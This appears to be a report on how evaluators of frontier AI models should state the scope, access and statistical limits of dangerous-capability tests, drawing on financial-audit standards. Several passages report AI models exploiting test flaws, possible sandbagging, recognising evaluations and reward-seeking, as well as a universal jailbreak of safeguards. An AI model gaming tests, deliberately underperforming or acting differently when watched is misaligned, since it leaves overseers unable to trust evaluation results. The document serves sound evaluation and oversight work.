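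The 4.9% figure is a one-sided bound. Some researchers use the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which gives 6.0% for the same 60 failures. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, uses the two-sided method and gives 3.6% for no events in 100 trials, where the one-sided bound would be 3.0%. Either bound is acceptable if the evaluator states which one they used.

At a success rate of 4.9%, an attacker who took on twenty similar targets would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Sixty tasks are also too few to reliably detect rare successes. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 60 more than half the time. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need 299 tasks for such a model to have less than a 5% chance of failing them all.

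The calculation also depends on what the evaluator counted. Sixty attempts at one task give a bound for that task alone, whereas one attempt at each of sixty tasks gives a bound for the pool. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero or near-zero results that developers had published and found that the developers had counted different things. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each, and Google reported allowing Gemini between 5 and 30 tries, depending on the difficulty. A bare "0%" may have been rounded, so it doesn't establish that the count was exactly zero.

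#### Task families outside the sample

The bound covers only the pool that the evaluator drew from. If all 60 tasks involved breaking into websites, they give no bound at all for reverse engineering, where the model's success rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose that reverse engineering makes up a fifth of the tasks an attacker would face. The overall rate could then be as high as

0.8 × 4.9% + 0.2 × 100% ≈ 24%

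Spreading the same 60 tasks over six families, with ten in each, closes that gap and keeps the bound for the whole mixture at 4.9%. However, ten failures in any one family are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26% there. An evaluator should therefore give the number of tasks per family as well as the total.

The worry about families is realistic, because one model's results can differ greatly between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success on individual challenges was 100% in network attack simulation and 52% in evasion. The model gained 15 percentage points over GPT-5.6 Sol in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only one in evasion, so someone who had tested only evasion would have missed the larger gain.

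Statistical methods can help with unexpected failures inside the pool being sampled. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of meeting a type of failure that testing has not yet revealed. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed population of 4,961 to compare the bound with the true probability. They could do this because they knew the population and sampled from it at random. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely can, since nobody has a complete list of possible cyberattacks to draw from.

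In practice, evaluators write or collect tasks that seem relevant, and the bound then applies to a hypothetical larger pool of similar tasks. AISI handles this well by stating the limit with its estimate: Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, but only if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's own test suite. Kaur treats resemblance to real use as a separate condition from sample size. Adding a thousand tasks that don't resemble real use would narrow the bound without making it more relevant to the threat.

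#### From single steps to a campaign

Some evaluators divide a long attack into milestones and start the model from a prepared state at each one, because a model that always fails early would otherwise never reach the later steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what failure on every attempt in such tests implies about an attacker who keeps trying.

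In their example, a task has four milestones and the model fails ten times at each. The evaluator wants to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt means one try at one milestone. If the attacker keeps all progress after a failure, the same record supports it for only 10 attempts.

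So the evidence is far stronger for a network where defenders remove intruders completely than for one where nobody notices them. The proof also assumes that attackers can't skip a milestone, and that they never have a better chance at a step than the model had from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check the second assumption. An evaluator who uses this method should state what the attacker in the threat model loses when an attempt fails.

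### Modalities

Changing the modality can alter a model's performance as much as changing the task, and testing more text tasks does not make up for leaving a modality untested.

When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o's persuasiveness in 2024, it rated text and voice separately. Voice was low risk, while text "marginally" crossed into medium, and the published scorecard gave a single label of medium (Samadi, 2026, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*). An evaluator who had tested only speech would have reported a low risk. The example is old and the difference was small, but it shows that testing one modality cannot replace testing the other. A text-only test of a current model, for instance, does not show whether it could deceive someone during a live phone call.

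**Languages.** An evaluator who tests only in English doesn't learn how well the model would help an attacker who works in another language, or how well it would persuade people who speak that language. AISI now names languages when it describes a test. Its RealityTest benchmark of June 2026, which tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, covers five languages in text and speech. That test concerns behaviour, but an evaluator of capabilities could state language coverage just as briefly.

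**Images.** Image input matters most where the main obstacle is practical. Novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues valued YouTube above every other resource. They might have gained more from a model that could look at a photograph of a failed cell culture and work out what had gone wrong than from one that only answers typed questions. This is an inference, since the trial did not measure the effect of images separately. It justifies marking images "not tested" in a biology declaration, but it is too weak to estimate what a test would find.

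**Tool use.** OpenAI's guide *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes how results depend on the "harness", meaning the tools, memory and control software around a model. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as the model's working text fills up. An evaluator who left compaction out would have underestimated the model on those tasks. "Tool use: tested" is therefore too vague, and a declaration should list the tools. In AISI's runs on Zero Energy, for example, the models had a computer with standard attack software but no internet connection, so the runs don't show what they could do with web access.

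**Fine-tuning.** A model can gain ability from further training on examples of a task. Goemans and colleagues say that tools, supporting software and fine-tuning can all dramatically improve performance, and they warn that a state might have training data that no evaluator can obtain, such as a private collection of software flaws. A developer can limit fine-tuning if users can reach the model only through the developer's service, but anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. An attestation that covers only the original version of an open-weight model therefore leaves out the versions that a serious attacker would be most likely to use.

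### Capability, safeguard and comparison claims

Two evaluators who give the same model the same tasks could still need different scope statements if they want to support different claims. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes three kinds of claims.

| Claim | What the evaluator wants to know | What the scope statement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do this with the best realistic set-up? | Tools, budget, methods of elicitation, and why the set-up matches a capable user's |
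| Safeguard | Do the protections withstand this kind of attack? | Which protections were on, and the attacker's skill, methods and effort |
| Comparison | Which model does better under equal conditions? | The shared tasks, scoring, tools and budget, and what the fixed set-up holds back |

An attestation that a model is below a capability threshold is a claim about what the model can do, and evidence gathered for another purpose may not support it. For example, AISI measured a 16-minute time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using simple software around the model and only 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) per task. AISI chose this setup to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that it understates what models can do. The figure is useful for tracking progress, but an evaluator who presented it as the limit of the model's ability would be misusing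 it.

Anyone making a capability claim should also disclose whether performance was still improving when the budget ran out. If it was, OpenAI recommends describing the result as a lower bound. This applies to AISI's work on The Last Ones, where models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens. A lower bound can support the claim that a model can do something, but it is poor evidence that a model can't.

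Claims about safeguards depend on how hard someone tried to break them. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its protections on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that applied the pattern throughout a conversation. A tester who only typed in harmful requests could have claimed at most that the safeguards resist simple prompting.

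The distinction matters most when a model refuses to do the tasks, because a careless evaluator could report the 4.9% bound for sixty refusals. The refusals reveal nothing about the model's underlying ability, and they are only weak evidence about its safeguards because nobody tried to bypass them.

Other faults can produce false reassurance. A task with a missing file is impossible, so failing it is not evidence about the model's ability. If 20 of the 60 tasks were unsolvable, only 40 failures would count, and the bound would be 7.2%. A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research checked GPT-5.5 for this by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. OpenAI concludes that readers should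 see both findings, and a scope statement can include both.

OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but that is not a strong reason to distrust this advice, because most of it would lead evaluators to find more capability. A more important limit is that the playbook excludes claims about misalignment. Evaluators who cover loss of control may need to make such claims and would have to find guidance elsewhere.

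### A specimen declaration

A declaration can cover all this in about ten lines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* to define precisely what they are measuring and to "acknowledge any excluded aspects." The document does this itself by listing the types of evaluation it doesn't cover, including safeguard tests and studies of how much a model helps people.

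The declaration also has to state the model version, the budget and the effort put into elicitation, since the result holds only under those conditions. Leaving out the version can cause confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of a public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people relying on tests of two different versions.

The following example is for an invented model that failed every task. The bound for each half of the tasks is higher than the overall bound because it is based on only 30 failures.

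> This attestation covers the model's capability for cyber offence with safeguards switched off. We did not test safeguards, compare models, or test for CBRN, loss of control or harmful manipulation. In our threat model, a person with no security training points the model at a small company's web server and leaves it to steal customer records. We did not test skilled or state attackers, people working alongside the model, or industrial systems. We gave the 3 November release of version 2.1 one attempt at each of 60 exercises drawn at random from our private pool, 30 on finding flaws in web applications and 30 on exploiting them. A human expert had solved every exercise first. The model worked in English text with a command line and a code editor, and we did not test images, speech, other languages, web access or fine-tuned versions. We allowed 50 million tokens per task and used three rounds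 of prompt revision. The model solved none of the exercises, which gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate of 4.9% for tasks like those in the pool, or 9.5% for either half alone. A larger token budget might change the result. We give no bound for reverse engineering, cryptography, evading detection, or linking steps into a complete attack, because we did not sample those tasks. We read all 60 transcripts and found no refusals, broken tasks or signs of deliberate failure.

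## Why an area is missing: choice, refusal, failure or secrecy

The specimen declaration lists CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation as untested, but it doesn't give a reason. Readers need the reason to decide what to do next. For example, a government could pay for the missing tests if the evaluator ran out of money, but funding wouldn't help if the developer refused access.

Brundage and colleagues give resource constraints, inapplicability and denial of access as example reasons for excluding an area, but a blank in a report can correspond to at least six different situations. The table shows what an evaluator might write for biology in each one.

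| State | What happened | Possible entry for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | The harm can't arise from this model | "The model produces only music." |
| Excluded by agreement | The two sides left the area out before testing began | "We agreed with the developer to test cyber only." |
| Dropped | The evaluator meant to test the area but lacked time, staff or money | "We planned tests but ran out of money." |
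| Blocked | The developer refused access that the tests needed | "The developer would not give us a version without safeguards." |
| No usable result | The evaluator ran tests but can't draw a conclusion from them | "We ran tests but can't interpret the scores." |
| Undisclosed | The evaluator has a result and the report omits it | "We have a result and are withholding it." |

The three examples cover areas that are not applicable, dropped or blocked, but not exclusions by agreement, tests without a usable result or undisclosed results. Brundage and colleagues meant them only as illustrations, and they also ask auditors to describe the limitations of the engagement and any reservations, where a failed test could be reported. But an evaluator who used only these three categories could not accurately explain why biology was missing if the developer had hired them only to test cyber.

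An area left out by agreement is an exclusion. Dropped, blocked and failed tests are scope limitations if the agreed scope required them. An undisclosed result is neither, because the evaluator has the evidence.

A scope table needs more marks than "tested" and "not tested" to distinguish the six states. An evaluator could truthfully mark biology "tested" when the tests had failed or the result was secret, and many readers would assume that the model had passed.

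### What a reader may infer

Of the six entries, only "not applicable" should reassure a reader, and only if the reason for it is correct. An evaluator who thinks a model is too weak to help with biology shouldn't use this entry, because that is a judgement about capability and needs tests to support it. The entry can also stop being valid when a developer adds image input or tools to the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change.

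Readers can't infer anything about the model from an exclusion by agreement, but they may learn something about the engagement if the report identifies who proposed it. A lack of biology tests is less worrying if the firm offers only cyber tests than if the developer asked it not to test biology.

Readers also learn nothing about the model from a dropped area, but they may learn something about the evaluator's priorities. AISI points out that no evaluator has unlimited money, people and time. In a paper that AISI summarises, France's national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which tests are relevant to decisions. If an evaluator did this, they presumably dropped the area they thought mattered least, and readers can disagree with that ranking. But if biology went untested because the cyber tests overran, its absence doesn't indicate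 how important the evaluator thought it was. Evaluators should explain in the report why they dropped an area.

A refusal can be evidence about the model, depending on why developers refuse. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous skill. If developers refuse access equally often whether or not the skill is there, a refusal leaves the estimate at 10%. If they refuse 80% of the time when the model has the skill and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the estimate rises to

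(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

These figures are invented, but developers do have innocent reasons to refuse. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its next words may be able to work out details of its architecture. A malicious evaluator could also misuse a version without safeguards. A reader who knows the developer's reason can better judge how suspicious the refusal is. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a later paper on evaluators who work inside companies, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers grant every request for information unless they have a specific reason not to, and share that reason with the evaluator. The evaluator could then publish at least the kind of reason,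 such as trade secrets or lack of staff.

A reader who is told that a result is undisclosed can infer that somebody knows it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute takes maximum transparency as the default and wants reports that let readers assess an evaluation's quality and limits. Evaluators can meet that aim while withholding hazardous test material, but not while hiding that they ran a test. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that when a developer has redacted a report, the evaluator should say whether the redactions are material to the conclusions. Publishing the scope of a withheld result without revealing the result is a separate problem.

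### Tests that ran and settled nothing

METR, for example, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but got no usable result. Its three estimates (11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours) differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited flaws in the tests.

Each scoring rule depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data. Counting the exploits as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that finding a flaw shows the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding them leaves only the attempts in which the model didn't cheat, which may not be typical. The estimate also becomes very imprecise, and the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

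The 11.3-hour figure is not a safe minimum, even though it comes from the least generous scoring rule, because its interval goes down to 5 hours and any cheating that METR missed would have raised it. An evaluator who published only that figure would be presenting a scoring choice as a measurement. METR published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depended on that choice. The exploits are also a finding in themselves, and they matter to anyone worried about loss of control.

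When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised the tests, according to Charnock and colleagues. A low rate could mean that the model was honest or that it behaved well because it suspected someone was watching, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

Apollo was testing behaviour, but the same doubt applies to capability, because a model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately fail it. There are signs that the problem can grow during training. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% later in the same training process. They also describe an Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which had learned to seek reward. Anthropic's automated alignment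 tests found no severe misalignment in it, yet it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who had run only the automated tests would not have known that their clean result was unusable.

Every test result has some uncertainty, so evaluators need a rule for when to write "no usable result" instead of giving a wide interval. One reasonable rule is to call a result unusable for a threshold when defensible readings of it fall on both sides. If the threshold were 40 hours, for instance, METR's figures would put GPT-5.6 Sol below it under one scoring rule and above it under the other two. The same result may still be usable for a different threshold.

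An evaluator whose deception test was inconclusive may prefer to write "we excluded deception" rather than "we tested deception and can't tell", because an exclusion sounds like a decision rather than a defeat. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. They want this mainly to prevent convenient reinterpretation, but it would also show when a planned test was missing from the final report.

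### How access shapes scope

Much of what an evaluator can test depends on decisions the developer makes before the work starts. The EU Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and mentions three standards that could count, without specifying what any of them involves. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three access levels to match:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
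|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, safety filters on or off | System prompt, hazardous topics in the training data, brief statements about the developer's own test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Also further training on the evaluator's data, probabilities of each next word, control over how the model picks words | Also detailed test methods and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
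| AL3, "more innovative" | Also the model's internal states, and training towards goals the evaluator specifies | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The matching is their interpretation, and they concede that the Code can be read in other ways. They also relied on public information about current practice, so the levels may not reflect all the access that developers grant.

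For a scope statement, the levels of access are most useful for working out which tests an evaluator couldn't have run. Without a version of the model that answers dangerous questions, a biology evaluator may see only refusals. An evaluator who can't train the model further can't test what a well-equipped attacker might get out of an open-weight release. Access to internal states may help catch a model that is failing on purpose. More access of one kind doesn't generally make up for a lack of another. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues give the example of backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Backdoors are very hard to find by questioning the model, even for someone who has the entire training data.

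Time limits scope in the same way. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software that a model needs for long tasks, or repeat runs that went wrong. They can run existing tests, so they tend to cover the domains that have them. Deeper access can compensate a little, since seeing the model's output probabilities gives a precise estimate from fewer samples. But evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which falls short of even AL1, regardless of what else Anthropic gave them.

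Even an accurate description of access may not show which state applies. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The volume of material was a capacity problem. The lack of access looks like blocked access, but it counts as blocked in the sense used here only if OpenAI refused, and saying that the investigators couldn't get access doesn't establish a refusal.

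Regulators may be able to overcome some refusals, though a private evaluator would still have to negotiate access. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, welcomed draft EU rules on the Commission's powers to evaluate models. The draft covers model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer's employees have.

### What evaluators disclose about access

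Readers of past reports have usually learned more about what evaluators tested than about the conditions they worked under. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they covered various matters, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). All 20 scored at least 1 on what the evaluators had tested, with an average of 1.25. The average for access and resources was 0.35, with seven reports giving minimal information and thirteen giving none. Many of the 20 are developers' accounts of their own models, where outside access is less of an issue, but four of the seven reports by Apollo Research, METR or AISI also scored 0 on access and resources.

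The first version of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for such work, dates from December 2025. According to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, its operating conditions are that evaluators have enough technical access, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Technical access means at least open-ended questioning and ideally access to the model's internals. On disclosure, Brundage and colleagues summarise the standard as covering the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication.

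Disclosing limits on access would reveal most blocked areas. Disclosing constraints on publication would warn readers that the report might omit existing results and that the evaluator might not be free to mention a refusal. But an evaluator could satisfy all four items without giving a reason for each missing area, so a failed test or a dropped domain could go unexplained. Putting one of the six states in every empty row of a scope table would supply those reasons with little extra work.

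Outsiders can't easily work out later why an area is missing. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes and found no record of Kenya's institute running any models itself. They warn that "not documented" means the work wasn't reported, not that it didn't happen. Even if Kenya ran no models, readers can't tell from the documents whether it lacked the means or had agreed to specialise in other work.

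### One week of access

Suppose a developer offers an evaluator five working days with a new model. The evaluator has cyber tests ready, but its biology tests would take fifteen days. They agree to test cyber only, the developer supplies everything it promised, and the evaluator finishes on time. The missing biology tests could be an exclusion or a scope limitation.

The argument for calling missing biology tests an exclusion is that the agreed scope didn't require them. Anyone with the contract can check the scope, but nobody can check how willingly the evaluator agreed to it. The evaluator could also have turned the work down. Every evaluation has a deadline, so if deadlines created limitations, every report would have one and readers would stop noticing them.

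The developer may also have had ordinary reasons for offering a week. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes developers as bringing in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Longer access can delay a release, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests a different version from the one the developer releases.

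The argument for calling it a limitation is that the label shouldn't depend on when the developer refuses. If the developer had agreed to twenty days and both domains, then cut access to five days once work began, the same biology tests would be missing for the same reason, and everyone would call that a scope limitation. If an early refusal counts as an exclusion and a late one as a limitation, a developer that wants a clean report has a reason to refuse early. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes can let companies meet their commitments in form but not in substance.

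On this view, the evaluator's consent matters little because the developer controls the model. Adan and colleagues found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on other people's infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This illustrates the point but doesn't prove it, because the result is partly built into their scale, which rates anyone whose infrastructure can be withdrawn as "partial" at best.

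On balance, the omission of biology is better called an exclusion, provided that the evaluator also states the cause. The definition then stays checkable. The concern behind the limitation argument is that this label could hide the developer's decision, but it doesn't if the report says that biology was left out because access lasted five days. Readers should give the gap the same weight as if the developer had cut the time halfway through.

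AEF-1's conditions are unlikely to expose this kind of gap, because they measure access against what the evaluator is testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Five days may well be sufficient for cyber alone, so an evaluator can meet the condition by narrowing the scope. The Code's norm of at least 20 business days for most evaluations stays the same when the scope narrows. An evaluator with five days can report that they had a quarter of the normal time and what they would have tested in the remaining days.

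Evaluators might exaggerate that last part, since it costs nothing to claim that one would have tested everything. A plan dated before the developer made its offer is better evidence, and the entry could cite it:

> Biology was excluded by agreement on 2 March. Our draft plan of 20 February included biology tests that need fifteen working days of access, but the developer offered five.

A firm that does only cyber work might sign the same contract. Its draft plan would never have mentioned biology, and its entry would say that it doesn't offer biology tests. The ministry would then need to find another evaluator, rather than ask the developer for more time as it would after reading the entry above.

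## How auditors report evidence they could not obtain

An evaluator who has recorded why the biology tests are missing must still decide whether to sign a conclusion about the model and how to word it. Financial auditors have detailed rules for the same kind of decision, which they face when a company has lost its records or won't let them see a subsidiary's books.

An auditor examines a company's financial statements (its balance sheet, its statements of income and cash flow, and the notes) and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. An opinion without reservations is called "unmodified". International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the rules for every other kind. Countries can adopt it with their own additions. One of the newest versions is *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland)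 705* (2026), which the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, revised in May 2026 for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

The revision did not change the core rules on missing evidence. The Irish text has the same grounds for modifying an opinion, the same definition of "pervasive" and the same table of outcomes as IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, which has applied since 2016. The Irish regulator, IAASA, replaced "listed entity" with "publicly traded entity" throughout the revised standards, according to its *Feedback Paper Narrow Scope Revisions to the ISAs (Ireland) and ISQMs (Ireland)* (2026). The international amendments behind this change, IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments to the ISQMs, ISAs and ISRE 2400 (Revised)* (2025), altered ISA 705 only in the assumed circumstances of the five specimen reports at the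 end.

### Two grounds and three opinions

Under ISA 705, an auditor must modify the opinion if the evidence shows a material misstatement, which is a difference between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. The auditor must also modify it if they can't get enough suitable evidence to conclude that the accounts are free from material misstatement. Auditors call this second case a limitation on the scope of the audit.

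The auditor must then judge whether the problem is material and whether it is pervasive. Under the standard wording for auditors' reports, which appears in IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025), misstatements are material if they could reasonably be expected to influence users' economic decisions. An error of £50,000 could change a lender's view of a village shop but would make no difference to a large bank's lenders. Auditors have to consider misstatements together as well as singly, so ten small errors may be material even if none of them would be alone.

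"Pervasive" has a three-part definition. An effect is pervasive if, in the auditor's judgement, it meets any one of these conditions:

1. It is not confined to specific elements, accounts or items of the financial statements. For example, a faulty computer system might have corrupted every ledger.
2. It is confined in that way, but represents or could represent a substantial proportion of the financial statements. A single investment might make up nearly everything a company owns.
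3. It concerns disclosures, meaning the explanations that accompany the figures, and these are fundamental to users' understanding. The accounts might omit a lawsuit that could cost the company its main product.

The two judgements lead to one of three modified opinions:

| Ground | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
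| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts present the company's finances fairly except for a named matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts do not present them fairly. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

In the bottom row, the auditor may not know of any errors and has to judge how much damage any undetected ones could do. An auditor who has never seen a subsidiary's books can't issue an adverse opinion about them, however suspicious the circumstances, because an adverse opinion requires evidence. Accounts that receive a disclaimer may therefore be accurate or fraudulent.

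Both cells in the left column lead to a qualified opinion. An auditor who has found an error writes "except for the effects of" the matter, while one who could not obtain the evidence writes "except for the *possible* effects of" the matter. A hurried reader could easily miss the word "possible", which distinguishes missing evidence from a known error. Auditors may not use "subject to" or "with the foregoing explanation" instead, because IAASA considers these phrases insufficiently clear or forceful.

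Auditors must sometimes disclaim an opinion even when no evidence is missing, though ISA 705 reserves this for extremely rare circumstances. When a company faces several large uncertainties, the auditor may have enough evidence about each one but still be unable to form an opinion on the accounts as a whole because of how the uncertainties might interact.

### When another test is good enough

ISA 705 sorts the causes of missing evidence into three groups. Some are beyond the company's control, as when a fire destroys the records or a government seizes them indefinitely. Others come from the nature or timing of the auditor's work, as when the auditor is appointed too late to watch staff count the inventory. The rest are limits imposed by management, such as keeping the auditor away from the count or forbidding them to ask outsiders to confirm account balances.

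Whatever the cause, a blocked test is not a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence by an alternative procedure. Suppose an auditor misses the count of a warehouse on 31 December, but visits on 20 January and counts 9,400 units. The company's records show that it received 1,500 units in between and shipped 2,100. The auditor can work backwards:

9,400 − 1,500 + 2,100 = 10,000 units on 31 December

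If the balance sheet also shows 10,000 units, and the auditor has tested the delivery and shipping records and found them reliable, the missed count is no reason to modify the opinion. Readers want to know whether the inventory figure is right, and they lose nothing if the auditor established it another way. If the records are unreliable, the January count is weak evidence of December's inventory, and the limitation remains.

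The rule stops auditors from qualifying an opinion merely because they couldn't use the test they preferred. Under the same rule, though, an auditor who wants to keep a client may persuade themselves that a weak substitute is sufficient, and readers of an unmodified report wouldn't know about the substitution. METR similarly relied on other evidence when its time-horizon measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it disclosed the substitution.

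IAASA notes that when management blocks a test, this may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk and the decision whether to continue the engagement. So even if a substitute test satisfies the auditor about the inventory, the auditor may still have grounds to trust the managers less on other matters.

### When management imposes the limit

If managers restrict the audit after the auditor has accepted the work, and the restriction is likely to lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, the auditor has to go through a fixed sequence:

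1. **Ask management to remove the limit.**
2. **If management refuses, inform those charged with governance**, usually the board, and work out whether alternative procedures could supply the evidence. The auditor can skip the first part if everyone on the board also manages the company.
3. **If the evidence is still insufficient, judge the possible effects.** If they could be material but not pervasive, the auditor qualifies the opinion.
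4. **If they could be both material and pervasive, withdraw** from the audit where this is practicable and legal. Before leaving, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements they found that would have led to a modified opinion.
5. **If withdrawal isn't possible, disclaim.**

The first two steps give the company a chance to correct the problem. A finance director who has kept the auditor out of a warehouse may have acted without the board's knowledge, and the board has good reason to overrule the director if it would otherwise have to explain a qualified opinion to investors.

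The fourth step is harsher than the treatment of evidence lost by accident. A pervasive gap leads to a disclaimer if a fire destroyed most of a company's records, but if managers withheld the evidence, the auditor's first option is to withdraw from the audit. ISA 705 doesn't give a reason for the difference. A plausible one is that auditors depend on managers' honesty throughout an audit, and managers who conceal a large part of the accounts give the auditor reason to doubt the rest.

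Outsiders may learn less from an auditor who withdraws than from one who stays and disclaims an opinion, but several provisions reduce this problem. An auditor who has substantially finished may complete as much of the audit as possible, issue a disclaimer that explains the limit, and then withdraw. Auditors of public bodies may be legally unable to withdraw. In Ireland, an auditor who ceases to hold office generally has to notify IAASA within a month and give the reason for resigning. Auditors of Irish "public interest entities" also have to tell the relevant authority about anything that may lead them to refuse an opinion or to give a qualified or adverse one.

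This sequence applies only to limits that management imposes after the auditor accepts the engagement. Other rules govern engagements that are narrow from the start.

### An inventory the auditor never saw

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) gives a worked example in *Limitation on the Scope of the Audit* (2021). A company appoints an auditor after its year-end inventory count. The auditor tries other procedures but can't confirm that the inventory existed or what condition it was in. The auditor finds no other problems in the accounts. The auditor judges that the effects of any undetected misstatement could be material but not pervasive, which calls for a qualified opinion.

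The first change is to the heading, which becomes "Qualified opinion". The "except for" phrase then goes inside the opinion sentence, before the favourable part, so a reader comes to the exception first. A shortened version, with an invented amount, might read:

> **Qualified opinion.** In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the matter described below, these accounts give a true and fair view of the company's position on 31 December and its profit for the year. **Basis for qualified opinion.** The company appointed us after 31 December, so we did not see its staff count the inventory, which the balance sheet values at £1.2 million. We tried to confirm the quantities by other procedures but could not, so we do not know whether the £1.2 million figure needs to change.

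ICAEW wants the basis paragraph to give the specific reasons for the qualification, making clear why the auditor couldn't obtain the evidence and why the effect on the accounts is material. ICAEW's own specimen describes the auditor's late appointment and the failed alternatives, but on materiality it gives only the value of the inventory and leaves readers to work out why that amount matters. A sentence comparing the inventory with the year's profit would help them.

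Because of the gap, the auditor also warns that other passages in the annual report may be wrong where they refer to the inventory or to related figures such as the cost of sales. British company law requires the auditor to report on the accounting records too, and in ICAEW's example the auditor states that they were unable to determine whether the company had kept adequate ones. If the company had kept no inventory records at all, the auditor could report a finding that its records were inadequate, rather than reporting that they don't know.

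One missed count can affect three years of reports, because each year's closing inventory is the next year's opening inventory:

cost of sales = opening inventory + purchases − closing inventory

ICAEW calls the year of the missed count 20X1. Even if the auditor attends the count at the end of 20X2, that year's opening figure remains unconfirmed, so the cost of sales and profit could be wrong. The auditor therefore has to qualify the 20X2 opinion too. The 20X3 figures may all be sound, but the auditor qualifies that year's opinion solely because the accounts still show the 20X2 figures for comparison. The missed count should no longer affect the 20X4 report.

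### Making the inventory larger

The auditor's answer depends on how much the uncounted goods are worth relative to the company. Suppose the company has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of £12 million and reports a profit of £1.2 million before tax. The table holds those figures fixed and shows, for different amounts of inventory, what would happen to the profit if a quarter of the goods did not exist.

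| Uncounted inventory | Share of net assets | Profit if a quarter is missing | Likely opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,000 | 0.1% | £1,197,000 | Unmodified |
| £1.2 million | 10% | £900,000 | Qualified |
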